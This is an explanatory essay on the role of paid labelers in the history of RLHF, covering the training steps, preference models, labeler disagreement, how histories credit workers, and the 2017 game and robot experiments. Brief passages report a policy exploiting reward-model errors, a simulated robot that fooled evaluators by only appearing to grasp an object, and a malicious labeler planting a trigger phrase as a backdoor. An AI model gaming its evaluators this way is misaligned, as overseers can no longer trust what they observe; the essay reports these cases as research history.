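# Paid data labelers in the history of reinforcement learning from human feedback

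## How RLHF works and where paid labelers enter

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a method of training an AI model on people's judgments of its outputs. Developers use it for tasks where most people can recognize a good result but nobody can write down a rule for producing it, such as writing a helpful reply or a fair summary. It is best known for its use in chat assistants such as OpenAI's ChatGPT. RLHF is now one stage of post-training, which turns a model that only continues text into one that answers questions.

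Developers pay people to make most of the judgments. Papers call these people annotators, contractors, raters or crowdworkers; "labelers" here refers to all of them. Compared with the original papers and press reports on each project from 2017 to 2026, do histories of RLHF leave the labelers out? And how does the account of the technique change when their work is included?

### The three steps

A language model first learns to predict the next word in a large body of text. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) compares a large model that had only this training with one that had also gone through post-training. Both were asked to continue "The president of the united states in 2006 was". The first gave George W. Bush's name, then went on to the governor of Florida, an executive order and the calendar for 2009. The second gave the name and the dates of Bush's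 two terms, then stopped.

RLHF usually has three steps. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how they were used to train InstructGPT, a set of OpenAI models that preceded ChatGPT.

In the first step, a labeler is given a prompt, such as a request for a story about a wise frog, and writes the answer that the model ought to give. Developers train the model to imitate these answers, called demonstrations, using the same next-word prediction as before. For the first InstructGPT models, labelers also wrote prompts, because customers seldom sent instructions to the plain GPT-3 model. InstructGPT's training set for this step had about 13,000 prompts, paired with answers.

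In the second step, the model produces several answers to one prompt, and a labeler ranks them. OpenAI's labelers ranked between four and nine answers at a time, so each ranking gave between six and 36 pairwise comparisons. OpenAI used 33,000 prompts for this step. Developers add the step because qualities like politeness or tone have no single correct answer to imitate. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a survey for statisticians, add that people often find it much easier to compare two answers than to write an ideal one. The developers use the comparisons to train a second model, the reward model, which takes a prompt and an answer and returns a single number.

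The third step needs no new labels. The language model answers another set of prompts (31,000 for InstructGPT), the reward model scores each answer, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the language model to make high-scoring answers more likely. Every score derives from choices labelers made in the second step. However, the reward model only approximates labelers' preferences, and training can produce a language model that gets high scores by exploiting the reward model's errors. A penalty limits this by keeping the language model close to its state after the first step. Developers can also have labelers compare the improved model's answers, retrain the reward model on those comparisons, and repeat the third step.

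### From choices to numbers

Turning a pile of choices into a score requires an assumption about how the two relate. RLHF normally borrows one from the statisticians Bradley and Terry, who published it in 1952. Each answer has a hidden reward *r*, and the chance that a labeler prefers answer A to answer B depends only on the gap between their rewards:

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{r_A}}{e^{r_A} + e^{r_B}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

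*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) fitted this formula to people's choices between short clips of games and simulated robots, and compared it to the Elo ratings used in chess. Just as the difference between two players' Elo ratings estimates the chance that one will beat the other, the difference between two outputs' rewards estimates the chance that a labeler will prefer one to the other.

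Suppose the reward model gives answer A a reward of 2 and answer B a reward of 1. The gap is 1, and the formula gives 1/(1 + 0.368), or about 0.73, so the model predicts that labelers will prefer A about 73% of the time. Rewards of 12 and 11 would give the same prediction, because the formula uses only the gap. If the gap were zero, the model would predict an even split, and if it were 3, the model would predict that labelers prefer A about 95% of the time.

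Training consists of finding rewards that make the labelers' recorded choices as probable as possible. For each comparison the developers compute a loss, a penalty for a poor prediction:

$$\text{loss} = -\log \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_{\text{chosen}} - r_{\text{rejected}})}}$$

If a labeler picks A in the example, the loss is about 0.31. If the labeler picks B, it is about 1.31, and training pushes the two rewards closer together. If a hundred labelers judge the same pair, and 73 choose A and 27 choose B, the average loss is smallest when the gap between the rewards is almost exactly 1. The 27 choices for B keep the gap from growing larger. If all hundred had chosen A, the best-fitting gap would have grown without limit.

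The formula does not determine the absolute level of the rewards, so researchers have to choose a zero point. Ouyang and colleagues set it so that the labelers' demonstrations scored zero on average.

### When labelers disagree or err

Most InstructGPT comparisons came from a single labeler, because collecting more judgments of each pair would have cost too much. A single choice of answer A over answer B looks the same in the data whether 73% or 99% of labelers would have made it, so the reward model has to learn how strongly labelers prefer A from comparisons on similar prompts and answers.

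Labelers still often disagreed. Ouyang and colleagues found that the labelers who produced their training data agreed with each other about 73% of the time. This matches the 73% in the worked example only by coincidence, since that figure is the share of labelers who prefer A in one pair. If every pair split that way, two labelers picked at random would agree only about 61% of the time.

Some disagreement comes from mistakes. Christiano and colleagues observed that people make mistakes at a steady rate however obvious the better option is, which the basic formula does not account for. They therefore assumed a 10% chance that a person answers at random. Under that assumption, even a very bad output wins one comparison in twenty, and those wins need not count as evidence of quality when the reward model is trained. People could also declare a tie, which counted as half a vote for each option,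 or decline to compare, which removed the pair from the data.

Random labeling errors average out as comparisons accumulate, but errors that many labelers share do not. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists the tendency to find longer answers more helpful among the common sources of faulty preference data. Lambert warns that models easily pick up this tendency from labelers, along with preferences for flattery and certain kinds of formatting. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) raises the possibility that changes in a labeler's state during the work distort judgments in a consistent direction, and that the trained model retains the distortion.

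Labelers can also disagree because they want different things, without any of them making a mistake. The standard method pools their choices as if they all had the same preferences. According to *PEBS* (2026), the resulting reward model fits an average rater who doesn't match any actual person. The pooling also amounts to a voting rule that nobody chose. *Distributional Preference Learning* (2023) identifies it as the Borda count, in which an option earns points for every rival it outranks on each ballot.

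Suppose three labelers rank three answers A, B, C, and two rank them B, C, A. Answer A beats each rival by three votes to two. But if the labelers judge every pair, A wins six comparisons and B wins seven, so B receives the highest reward. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) treats this failure to pick the option that wins every head-to-head contest as a known defect that RLHF inherits. A comparison also records which answer a person preferred but not by how much. In an example from *Distributional Preference Learning*, a minority of low-income students care a great deal about hearing of Pell Grants, a form of American student aid, but the fitted rewards give their preference too little weight. Collecting more pairs would not necessarily help. According to *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026), pairwise choices alone cannot reveal which types of labeler are in the pool;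 that requires rankings of three or more answers.

A more radical worry is that some of labelers' answers express no preference at all. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) draw on decades of survey research in which people answered questions without having a settled view. When the researchers removed the least consistent labelers from existing data, the majority verdict on whether something was harmful flipped for 18.6% of prompts. This result concerns contested judgments of harm, and they accept that labelers probably hold stable preferences where one answer is clearly better.

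Whether a developer should treat disagreement as noise depends on the labelers' role. In *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, Coyne (2026) distinguishes three roles. Labelers may apply the designers' judgment to cases the designers have no time to decide, in which case a labeler who departs from that judgment is wrong. They may provide evidence about facts or about what a community thinks, and when they are reporting community opinion, a split vote is a finding. Or they may have some authority, as a representative sample of the public, to decide how the model should behave. Coyne places InstructGPT's labelers in the first role because its researchers wrote the labeling instructions and described the model as aligned to their own preferences. The labelers' role also affects how much credit they could plausibly receive for a model's behavior.

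### Four kinds of paid work, and a fifth use for it

Demonstrations and comparisons are the labeling work of RLHF proper. Two other jobs often get mixed up with them.

| Work | What the labeler does | What the data are for |
|---|---|---|
| Writing demonstrations | Composes an example answer | Training the language model by imitation |
| Making comparisons | Chooses between outputs or ranks them | Training the reward model |
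| Tagging harmful text | Marks passages by category, such as violence or sexual abuse | Training a safety classifier |
| Red teaming | Tries to make the model produce harmful output | Recording failures, which developers can then train against |

Tagged text is used to train a safety classifier to detect harmful text, whereas RLHF uses a reward model to estimate which of two answers people would prefer. A developer can build either one without the other. Tagging is the kind of labeling easiest to mistake for RLHF, because both involve people reading and judging text. The distinction matters most for the workers in Kenya who tagged harmful text for OpenAI, because popular accounts often describe their work as part of RLHF.

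Red teaming can provide material for the other labeling jobs. Ouyang and colleagues proposed, as future work, that labelers look for a model's worst behavior and that the results be labeled and added to the training data. The same workforce may also do several jobs. Anthropic, the developer of Claude, included selecting preferred outputs, evaluating outputs against various criteria and adversarial testing among its data workers' tasks in a statement quoted in *Decoding Alignment* (2025).

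Labelers also produce the evidence that training has worked. OpenAI evaluated InstructGPT mainly by how often labelers preferred its outputs. When it reported that a version with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) did better than GPT-3 with 175 billion, it meant that labelers had chosen the smaller model's answers more often. The same labelers also marked outputs for sexual or violent content. This resembles tagging for a safety classifier, but OpenAI used the marks to assess the model, and a separate automatic tool supplied toxicity scores. A history that describes only the training data would therefore omit part of the labelers' work.

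### What counts as omission

The complaint that histories "omit" labelers can mean several things. To test it, one has to be able to open a paper, textbook or article and check. Four levels are enough:

1. **Absent.** The text refers to "human feedback" or "human preferences" but to no people who supply them.
2. **Mentioned.** Labelers appear only as a cost or a source of data. "Human feedback is expensive to collect" belongs here, and so does a bare "humans rank the outputs".
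3. **Described.** The text contains at least one checkable fact about the labelers or their work beyond that: how many there were, what instructions they followed, what they wrote, what they earned.
4. **Named.** At least one labeler appears as an individual. The name of a vendor, a company that supplies labelers, does not count.

Two audits have checked what technical papers report about their labeling. *"Garbage In, Garbage Out" Revisited* (2021) audited 200 machine-learning application papers. Of these, 45 involved original human labeling, and most of those gave no information about pay. *Who Annotates in NLP?* (Kunilovskaya, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to examine 1,603 papers on language processing from 2018 to 2025. The papers said how labelers were recruited for 90.4% of labeling tasks, but released the guidelines for only 34.1% and described labeler training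 for 18.7%. They documented labeling for model evaluation less fully than labeling for new datasets. The search terms favored papers that mention annotation prominently, so the true rates across the field may well be lower.

By the coarser scale above, many of those papers would reach the third level for what they report about recruitment alone. The scale is therefore lenient, and a history that falls below "described" omits even details that technical papers routinely include. A low level does not show that anything improper happened. Kunilovskaya and colleagues do not assume that a practice was absent because it went unreported, and a name may have been left out to protect the person's privacy. A fair test records how each work treats both researchers and labelers, because a history that names half a dozen researchers and no labelers differs from a technical survey that names nobody.

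## What histories of RLHF say about labelers

The criticism that histories of RLHF leave out labelers is about half right. Technical authors often describe labelers, sometimes in detail, but in chapters on data or risks. When they explain where the technique came from, they summarize a series of papers and either call the people who made the comparisons "humans" or don't mention them. Journalists and labor researchers name individual labelers, but the best known of these tagged harmful text, which is not part of RLHF proper. A close reading of selected works can show how labelers get left out, but not how often this happens across all writing on the subject.

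### The usual milestones

Technical accounts agree fairly well about the years since 2017. Lambert's textbook covers the history in a chapter called "A Tiny History of RLHF". It opens with TAMER, a 2008 method in which a person watched a computer agent and scored its actions. A model learned to predict the scores, and the agent used the predictions to choose its actions. The chapter then turns to the 2017 paper by Christiano and colleagues, which Lambert calls the primary reference. A 2019 paper from OpenAI applied the method to language models and established much of the vocabulary that researchers still use. The chapter goes on to cover summarization, question answering with a web browser, InstructGPT and, at the end of 2022, ChatGPT. It ends by listing other developers that use RLHF, including Anthropic, Meta and NVIDIA.

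Authors disagree more about where RLHF began. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) traces it to preference-based reinforcement learning, in which a program infers its goal from people's choices between behaviors instead of from numerical scores. Two groups introduced that method independently in 2011. Christiano and colleagues used the older name for their work in 2017, and the term RLHF came later. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies and colleagues, 2023) starts from revealed preference theory, the idea in economics that one can learn what people want from what they choose.

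*The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback* (Lambert, Gilbert and Zick, 2023) goes back furthest, to the *Port-Royal Logic* of 1662, which advised readers to weigh a good or an evil together with the probability that it will happen. The paper follows this idea through Jeremy Bentham, who thought that everything in life could be weighed, and Frank Ramsey's quantitative treatment in 1931 to the economic theory of utility. It also traces a separate history through control engineering and Richard Bellman's equations of the 1950s.

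Lambert and colleagues use this long lineage to question RLHF's assumptions. Engineers developed the mathematics of reinforcement learning for problems with a definite best answer, such as using the least energy. RLHF applies it to human preferences, which drift over time and depend on how someone presents the options. Lambert and colleagues list four assumptions that RLHF inherited from theory and six "presumptions" that it inherited from practice, one of which is that choices between pairs of outputs are a suitable basis for human values. Labelers enter this history as a reason to doubt the measurements. The paper warns that a person's preferences may shift while labeling many examples in a row, although the training method treats each judgment as independent.

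Even the oldest methods made assumptions about how people give feedback. Kaufmann and colleagues contrast TAMER with a later method called COACH. TAMER treats a person's score as a measure of how good an action is, assuming the agent does everything right afterward. COACH treats the score as relative to what the agent usually does at that stage of its training. A trainer might praise a clumsy agent for a decent move, then stop praising the same move once the agent has improved. This feedback is consistent under COACH's assumption, but under TAMER's the trainer seems to have changed their mind about the move. Kaufmann and colleagues explain this difference in one sentence, but they don't say who the trainers were.

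### History in one chapter, labelers in another

None of the historical passages in these works rates above "mentioned" on the four-level scale, and none names a labeler or a vendor. Labelers' names were available, since the InstructGPT paper thanks labelers individually in its acknowledgments. The same works treat labelers differently after the historical passages.

| Account | Where the history begins | Labelers in the historical passages | Labelers elsewhere in the work |
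|---|---|---|---|
| Kaufmann and colleagues | Direct human rewards, then preference-based learning (2011) | Absent | A separate section on the challenges of human labeling |
| Casper and colleagues | Revealed preference theory | Absent | Described |
| Lambert and colleagues | *Port-Royal Logic* (1662) | Mentioned | Described |
| Lambert's textbook | TAMER (2008) | Mentioned | Described |

The split is clearest in Lambert's textbook. In the history chapter, Lambert describes labelers only as "humans" who score actions or choose between clips. To show how much RLHF mattered to ChatGPT, Lambert quotes OpenAI's announcement of the product. OpenAI wrote that it had used the same methods as InstructGPT, "but with slight differences in the data collection setup". By OpenAI's account, then, the training method changed in how the company collected data. Lambert goes on to the next group of models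 without asking what the differences were.

In a second, shorter history in the introduction, Lambert writes that many developers doubted they needed RLHF at all after ChatGPT appeared. The doubt lasted longest among open projects, which could not afford data budgets of $100,000 to $1 million, and Lambert judges that the companies that adopted RLHF early won out. In the textbook's chapter on preference data, Lambert adds that many newcomers skip human data and use AI feedback (judgments made by a model) or a ready-made reward model. The price of labeling therefore helps explain both who had RLHF in 2023 and why others looked for substitutes. The labelers still rate only "mentioned" on the scale, because they appear as an expense.

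The passage is informal enough that an anecdote about a labeler would have fitted as well as the one Lambert tells about Chris Manning, a language researcher at Stanford. Lambert recalls that Manning thanked him for "saving DPO", a method that trains a model directly on comparisons without a separate reward model.

The chapter on preference data easily qualifies as "described." It shows the screen on which Anthropic's labelers talked with a model and picked the better of two replies. It also says that buyer and vendor agree on intricate written instructions, and names Scale AI as a vendor. A small contract, worth about $500,000, might bring weekly deliveries of data for six weeks, and the buyer can expect to discard more of the early batches than of the later ones. Lambert compares how vendors schedule their workforces, weeks or months ahead, to how laboratories schedule computing jobs. The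 chapter describes labeling from the customer's point of view and gives no wages, headcounts or labelers' names.

The same chapter also suggests why histories built on milestones tend to pass over labeling, however much the results depend on it. Comparisons are most useful when labelers judge outputs from the model in training or a close relative of it, so each new model needs new comparisons. Developers often collect these in rounds, and Meta used 14 rounds for Llama 2. Such repeated work doesn't have the date of invention or first paper that an algorithm has.

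Lambert offers the history chapter as a starting point, not a complete account, for understanding why the parts of the training process are what they are, and refers readers to surveys for more. A textbook for engineers can reasonably treat the origin of the algorithms separately from the purchase of data. But data collection is also a part of the process whose present form needs explaining, and no chapter describes how it developed.

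Lambert and colleagues come closer to including the labelers' work in 2023. In their review of earlier research, they note that the 2019 language experiments collected choices among four outputs at a time and that the later summarization research switched to pairs. They present this change in the labelers' job as a step in the technique's development. They say the technique moved to general question answering mainly because of larger models and larger human datasets. They call the 2019 data "user choices", although the people choosing were paid labelers.

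Lambert and colleagues also quote a 2018 research proposal's claim that learning from feedback would work whatever ethical outlook one held, "provided we can supply enough feedback". For them, this condition raises the question of whose preferences the developer includes and how it weighs them. The condition also leaves out who supplies the feedback. Later in the paper, they observe that "professional work-forces" produce the data for the most popular language models. They ask whether these workers follow their instructions or their own values, and whether repetitive labeling changes what they prefer. They also ask how professionals compare with volunteers, and how few people could represent a population.

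They had few answers in 2023. The textbook's 2026 edition repeats the observation about professional workforces almost word for word, and also says that it "opens up many questions" about who creates the data. The charge of omission therefore needs rewording on this point, because they acknowledged the gap but lacked published information to fill it. Lambert calls the collection of preference data one of the most opaque parts of RLHF, and adds that nobody has released an open model together with all its human preference data and the methods used to collect it.

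### Labelers as a source of error

Casper and colleagues give the fullest description of labelers among the technical works, and they give it in order to explain what can go wrong. They begin with a standard formula for the collection of feedback:

$$y_i = f(\mathcal{H}, x_i, \epsilon_i)$$

Here $x_i$ is an example of the model's output, such as a pair of replies, $\epsilon_i$ is random noise, and $y_i$ is the feedback. However many people give feedback, $\mathcal{H}$ stands for one human, whose wishes supposedly match a single reward function. Casper and colleagues present the formula as a simplification that fails to reflect reality in several ways, and they spend much of the paper on those failures.

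OpenAI chose labelers partly for their agreement with its researchers, so the preferences in the data were filtered before training began. About half of the labelers it reported on were Filipino or Bangladeshi, and about half were between 25 and 34 years old. Developers often pay by the example, which gives labelers a reason to hurry. Some workers hand their tasks to a chatbot, so the developer gets a chatbot's judgment instead of a person's. A malicious labeler who is allowed to hold any conversation with the model could plant a trigger phrase and reward bad behavior whenever it appears, although Casper and colleagues consider it unclear how feasible such an attack would be.

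Casper and colleagues discuss labelers at length, but mostly describe their faults. They present labelers as biased, careless or possibly hostile, and only occasionally as skilled. They do credit human judgment with making RLHF possible where nobody can write down a goal, but they attribute that judgment to people in general rather than to the labeling workforce.

Casper and colleagues discuss pay in two places in their paper. They first cite payment per example as one reason labelers make simple mistakes. Much later, in a passage on social and economic equity, they report that OpenAI paid workers in Kenya less than $2 an hour. Those workers tagged harmful text, a job outside RLHF proper. Shortly before that passage, Casper and colleagues list details that developers should disclose to the public or to auditors. The list includes how developers selected and trained the people who gave feedback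 and how they checked quality. It omits pay, even though the paper treats the method of payment as a cause of errors.

### Who gets called the inventor

Accounts outside the technical literature often credit RLHF to one person. Introducing Paul Christiano on a podcast, Dwarkesh Patel said that Christiano "led the invention" of RLHF at OpenAI, and a segment of the episode is called "How Paul invented RLHF". Technical authors use weaker verbs for the same work. Casper and colleagues write that the 2017 paper popularized the method now in use and brought it to the attention of deep learning researchers. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of RLHF*, a forum post that summarizes their findings, credits the 2017 paper with "prototyping" RLHF. If Kaufmann and colleagues are right about 2011, "invented" is too strong, though the later language work probably does descend from the 2017 paper.

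Christiano was more modest in a 2023 retrospective on his RLHF research, *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, where he called the technique a "basic solution" that would make it easier to work on harder problems. A commenter on the post credits ChatGPT to a team under John Schulman, another OpenAI researcher. The commenter doubts that the development of RLHF depended on its early advocates, since Schulman would probably have done "this or something else equally good". They disagree about which researchers deserve credit.

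Brian Christian's book *The Alignment Problem* (2020) is the best-known popular history of the wider field. According to a summary on the Alignment Forum, a website for AI safety research, the book traces ideas about reward and curiosity through machine learning, psychology and neuroscience. The notes to 80,000 Hours' podcast interview with Christian, *Brian Christian on the alignment problem*, describe one of the 2017 experiments in a single sentence, recounting how, over an hour, humans taught a robot to do backflips by telling it which of two movements looked more like a backflip. The notes rate only "mentioned" on the scale because they omit the humans' number, employer and names, but they do show that people did the teaching, which a history of methods alone would leave out.

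Some public accounts name labelers. TIME magazine's 2023 list of the most influential people in AI included both Christiano, a researcher, and Richard Mathenge, a labeler. Musau (2023) reported Mathenge's inclusion for a Kenyan broadcaster in *Kenya's Richard Mathenge makes Time Magazine's list of 100 most influential people*. TIME's *The 100 Most Influential People in AI 2023* (2023) also listed Alexandr Wang, then head of the vendor Scale AI, among its "Leaders". TIME recognized a second Kenyan labeler a year later, in *Mophat Okinyi* (2024).

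Much of the two men's recognition comes from what they did after the labeling. Musau introduces Mathenge as the organizer of the African Content Moderators Union, and Sundance Collab's *Richard Mathenge*, a speaker's biography, credits him with fighting for better working conditions. According to Sundance Collab, Okinyi founded an organization for technology workers in Africa. Labelers have been named for organizing other workers or speaking publicly about the job, whereas Christiano is known for his contribution to the technique.

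### Accounts that begin with the workers

Reporting on labelers covers a part of ChatGPT's history that the list of milestones leaves out. The central report is Perrigo's 2023 TIME investigation, *The $2 Per Hour Workers Who Made ChatGPT Safer*. In an interview about it, Columbia Journalism Review's *Uncovering the Labor Exploitation That Powers AI*, Perrigo says that employees of the vendor Sama read snippets of text and sorted them by type of toxicity. He was already working on the story when OpenAI released ChatGPT. Lambert's history chapter doesn't mention this work, which is defensible in a history of RLHF but would be a serious gap in a history of ChatGPT.

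A weakness of these accounts is that they seldom distinguish one training job from another. Perrigo's headline credits the workers with making ChatGPT safer, while TIME's description of the article credits them with making it "possible". The headline fits what a safety classifier does. "Possible" can be defended as a claim about the product's release, since OpenAI might not have released a chatbot that produced sexual abuse or hatred. But the model learned how to answer from other people's demonstrations and comparisons, and a reader who knows only the Kenyan story would not learn that those people existed. Musau's statement that Kenyan moderators helped "to train ChatGPT" leaves the same impression. Sundance Collab is more exact about Okinyi's work, specifying that the aim was to reduce harmful and toxic content.

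The distinction between labeling for a reward model and labeling for a safety classifier may hardly matter to a worker. According to TheWrap, Mathenge joined Sama in 2021 and first labeled people and vehicles in laser scans for self-driving cars. When that project ended, the company moved him to text for OpenAI's models, which for him was one more assignment from the same employer. 404 Media's *AI Is African Intelligence*, a report from Nairobi, also treats labeling as an industry. Its reporter found that nearly everyone he spoke to in Kenya had been a data labeler or content moderator or knew someone who had. One labeler he quotes speaks of a supply chain and connects labor rights with the environment. This industry-wide view explains where the labor supply comes from, but does little to explain why one set of judgments went into a reward model and another into a safety classifier.

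Books have more room to cover both the technique and the labelers. Karen Hao's *Empire of AI* (2025) is a history of OpenAI in which Kenyan workers, including Okinyi, appear alongside executives and researchers. Hao connects the demand for labeling to the company's decision to turn its research into products, a cause missing from the technical lineages and the profiles of inventors. Because the book follows one company, it covers less of how the technique developed elsewhere. Readers will also need a technical source to learn how labelers' choices become scores.

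*Feeding the Machine* (2024), by James Muldoon, Mark Graham and Callum Cant, covers a different occupation in each chapter. Its data annotator works in Uganda and reviews footage of drivers, a task unrelated to RLHF. The book helps explain how outsourcing firms organize labeling, including the habits and workforces that AI developers could later draw on. It is not a complete history of RLHF because its subject is the labor behind AI in general.

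The Data Workers' Inquiry, a research project led by the sociologist Milagros Miceli, has data workers investigate their own workplaces and report on their jobs in their own words. Their accounts are relevant to RLHF when deadlines, unclear instructions or fear of losing pay affect their judgments. But labelers often do not know which model their work will train, so even those who describe a judgment in detail can seldom say how it affected a finished system.

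## The 2017 game and robot experiments

In 2017, researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind trained agents, programs that learn by trial and error, to play Atari games and move simulated robots. The agents learned from contractors' judgments instead of the score. Christiano and colleagues, whose paper popularized RLHF, printed the contractors' instructions in an appendix and recorded who labeled each task, so the labelers' role is unusually easy to reconstruct.

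### The job

Contractors signed up for slots in a spreadsheet, then opened a web page that showed two clips side by side, each one to two seconds long. *Learning through human feedback* (Leike, Martic and Legg, 2017), DeepMind's announcement of the work, shows the screen for the game Qbert, with buttons for left, right, a tie and "can't tell". Contractors could use the arrow keys to answer faster, and they took three to five seconds per pair on average. Each robot task needed 700 judgments and each Atari game 5,500.

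Contractors had instructions to "select the one in which better things happen" and to judge only what they saw in the clip, even if one agent had more lives left or had reached a higher level. Before labeling an Atari game, they had to play it for five minutes, because short clips can make little sense to someone who has never tried the game. If the clips ran out for more than a couple of minutes, contractors were to "ping @tom on slack", presumably co-author Tom Brown.

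Some of the rules were much more exact. Contractors judged clips of Hopper, a one-legged robot, first by movement to the right, and used height to break ties. For a double pendulum, a clip in which the pendulum was high half the time and low the other half ranked below one in which it stayed in between throughout, so contractors had to penalize large errors more than proportionally. In the Atari games, they were to treat a clip that began after the agent had died as average play, but one that might contain a single frame of the death as "definitely bad". The researchers had already written much of the goal in English, so in Coyne's terms the contractors were mostly applying the designers' judgment.

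Labelers needed a while just to understand what was happening in very short clips. Above a certain length, the time they took to judge a clip grew roughly in proportion to its length, and the researchers tried to use the shortest clips for which this was true. OpenAI's announcement, *Learning from human preferences* (2017), describes a robot that fooled its evaluators by placing its hand between the camera and an object, so that it only appeared to grasp the object. The researchers added thick white lines to the scene to help people judge depth.

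Timing mattered as well, because an agent's behavior changes as it trains and old comparisons stop covering what it does. For the robot tasks, a quarter of the comparisons came from an untrained agent. After that, the researchers wanted labels to arrive at a rate that fell with the number of frames *T* the agent had experienced:

$$\text{rate} \propto \frac{2 \times 10^6}{T + 2 \times 10^6}$$

The rate halves after two million frames and falls to a quarter after six million. Contractors worked at uneven speeds, so they could follow this schedule only approximately. One contractor deviated from the schedule while labeling Hopper, which made the published learning curve for that robot visibly irregular.

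### Who labeled what

Contractors did most of the labeling, but they did not label the backflip for which the paper is best known.

| Task | Labeler | Comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| Hopper, Walker, Swimmer, Ant, Pendulum, Double pendulum | Contractors | 700 each |
| Reacher, Cheetah | One of the authors | 700 each |
| Seven Atari games | Contractors | 5,500 each |
| Hopper doing backflips | The authors | 900 |
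| Cheetah running on one leg | The authors | 800 |
| Enduro, keeping level with other cars | The authors | About 1,300 |

By these figures, contractors made about 42,700 of the 47,100 comparisons, or 91%. At three to five seconds each, that is 36 to 59 hours of judging, or roughly one to one and a half working weeks for one person. An author labeled Reacher and Cheetah because time was short. The contractors' instructions also have an entry for keeping level with other cars in Enduro, which suggests that the researchers at least considered giving them that task.

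One or more of the authors taught the backflip, but the announcements didn't make this clear. DeepMind said that half an hour of feedback from "a non-expert" could be enough to train the system, and gave backflips as an example of what it could learn. OpenAI credited "a human evaluator", who gave 900 judgments in less than an hour. It added that its researchers had spent two hours writing a reward function for the same trick, and that the result was less elegant. Because the judgments also came from the authors, OpenAI was comparing two uses of researchers' time.

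The unnamed humans who teach a robot to backflip in later accounts were researchers, not contractors. The evidence that people who knew nothing about the algorithm could train an agent comes from the benchmark tasks, which are less memorable than the backflip.

### Where human judgment changed the results

In the racing game Enduro, Christiano and colleagues compared an agent trained by labelers with A3C, a standard algorithm that learned by trying random moves. Random moves seldom take a car past another, so A3C had few successes to learn from. The labelers tended to reward any progress toward passing a car, and their agent outscored A3C. Leike and colleagues called the agent's results superhuman. However, DQN, another standard algorithm, achieved comparable results using the game's own score. The labelers had made up for a weakness in A3C, but human feedback was not necessary to reach that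 level of play.

Human feedback also did well on Ant, a four-legged robot, where the agent learned significantly better from contractors' choices than from labels computed from the true reward. The contractors were told to put "standing upright" first and speed second. The true reward already contained a bonus for staying upright, but it was less useful than the contractors' judgments.

The helpful idea for Ant was in the instructions, and the contractors applied it. The instructions for Enduro were only to pass as many cars as possible and not get passed, with no mention of partial progress, so Enduro is better evidence that labelers contributed something of their own. But that evidence comes from a single training run, because the researchers ran each human-labeled experiment once.

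A peer reviewer of Christiano and colleagues guessed at the reason. The method assumes that people prefer the clip with the larger sum of rewards. The reviewer suspected that they judge something closer to value, meaning how well things are likely to go from that point on. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* later supported a version of this idea: *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022) compared the summed-reward assumption with one that uses regret, and regret described people's choices better. The regret of a clip σ is

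$$\text{regret}(\sigma) = \sum_t \left[ V^*(s_t) - Q^*(s_t, a_t) \right]$$

Here $V^*(s_t)$ is the most the agent could still earn from its situation at time *t*, and $Q^*(s_t, a_t)$ is the most it could earn given the action it took. If a driver could still earn 10 points but makes a move that limits the total to 7, that move has a regret of 3, regardless of the current score. A car that closes in skillfully on a rival has low regret even if the clip ends before it passes, which would explain the labelers' success on Enduro.

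Labelers' standards also depend on what researchers tell them. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025), Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues trained people to judge by summed reward or by regret, and their choices then closely followed the standard they had been taught. Changing only the question had a weaker effect, significant in some settings and not others. The wording of the 2017 instructions was therefore part of the method. Labelers asked where "better things happen" could favor a car that was catching up, which a question about "more points" would not have allowed.

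### A program in place of the labelers

Christiano and colleagues also ran the benchmark tasks with a program in place of the contractors. This "synthetic oracle" always chose the clip with the higher true reward. On the robot tasks, human feedback ranged from half as efficient as the oracle's to equally efficient, except on Ant, where it did better. On most of the Atari games, human feedback did about as well as the same number of synthetic labels or slightly worse. Often 5,500 human comparisons worked only as well as 3,300 synthetic ones. On Qbert, the agent trained by contractors never got past the first level, perhaps because short clips of that game are confusing.

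The researchers suggested three reasons for the gap on Atari: contractors made mistakes, contractors labeling the same run were inconsistent with one another, and they labeled at an uneven pace. A burst of labeling produces many comparisons of what the agent is doing at the time and few of what it does later. The researchers thought a better outsourcing process might fix the last two problems. The conference version of the paper by Christiano and colleagues omits this explanation but keeps the remark about the contractor and Hopper.

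So human judgment seldom improved on a programmed score where one existed. But the oracle only works where someone has already programmed a score. Building an oracle for the backflip would have required writing a reward function, which the experiment was meant to avoid.

The oracle did replace labelers in much of the research. Christiano and colleagues used its synthetic labels when they removed parts of their method one at a time to see which mattered. One of these tests showed why labeling had to continue throughout training. When all the labels came from the start of training, the Pong agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score any, which led to extremely long rallies. Later researchers on games and robots have continued to use synthetic labels. *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (September 2026) used only synthetic labels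 in its main experiments.

How well the oracle substitutes for human labelers depends on the stage of training. In *Can You Rely on Synthetic Labellers in Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning?*, Metcalf, Sarabia and colleagues (2024) had 50 people judge each pair of clips of a simulated walker, reusing the 2017 instructions for walking. After the first round of labels, the agent trained on human labels reached 87% of the performance of one trained on the true reward, while the agent trained on synthetic labels reached 69%. After the final round, the figures were 80% for human labels and 91% for synthetic ones. Metcalf and colleagues concluded that people find it harder to guide an agent once its behavior is close to the target.

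A scripted teacher can also miss things that people notice. *Preference Transformer* (2023) reports that in an experiment with a robot in a maze, human labelers considered which way the robot was heading, while the scripted teacher did not.

### What 5,000 judgments cost

In a footnote in the longer version of the 2017 paper, Christiano and colleagues estimated that 5,000 labels take about five hours, which would cost about $36 at the US minimum wage of $7.25. The computer for an Atari experiment rented for about $700 a month, so a run of about a day cost about $25. They concluded that further reductions in the amount of feedback would bring diminishing returns, because labor already cost about as much as computing.

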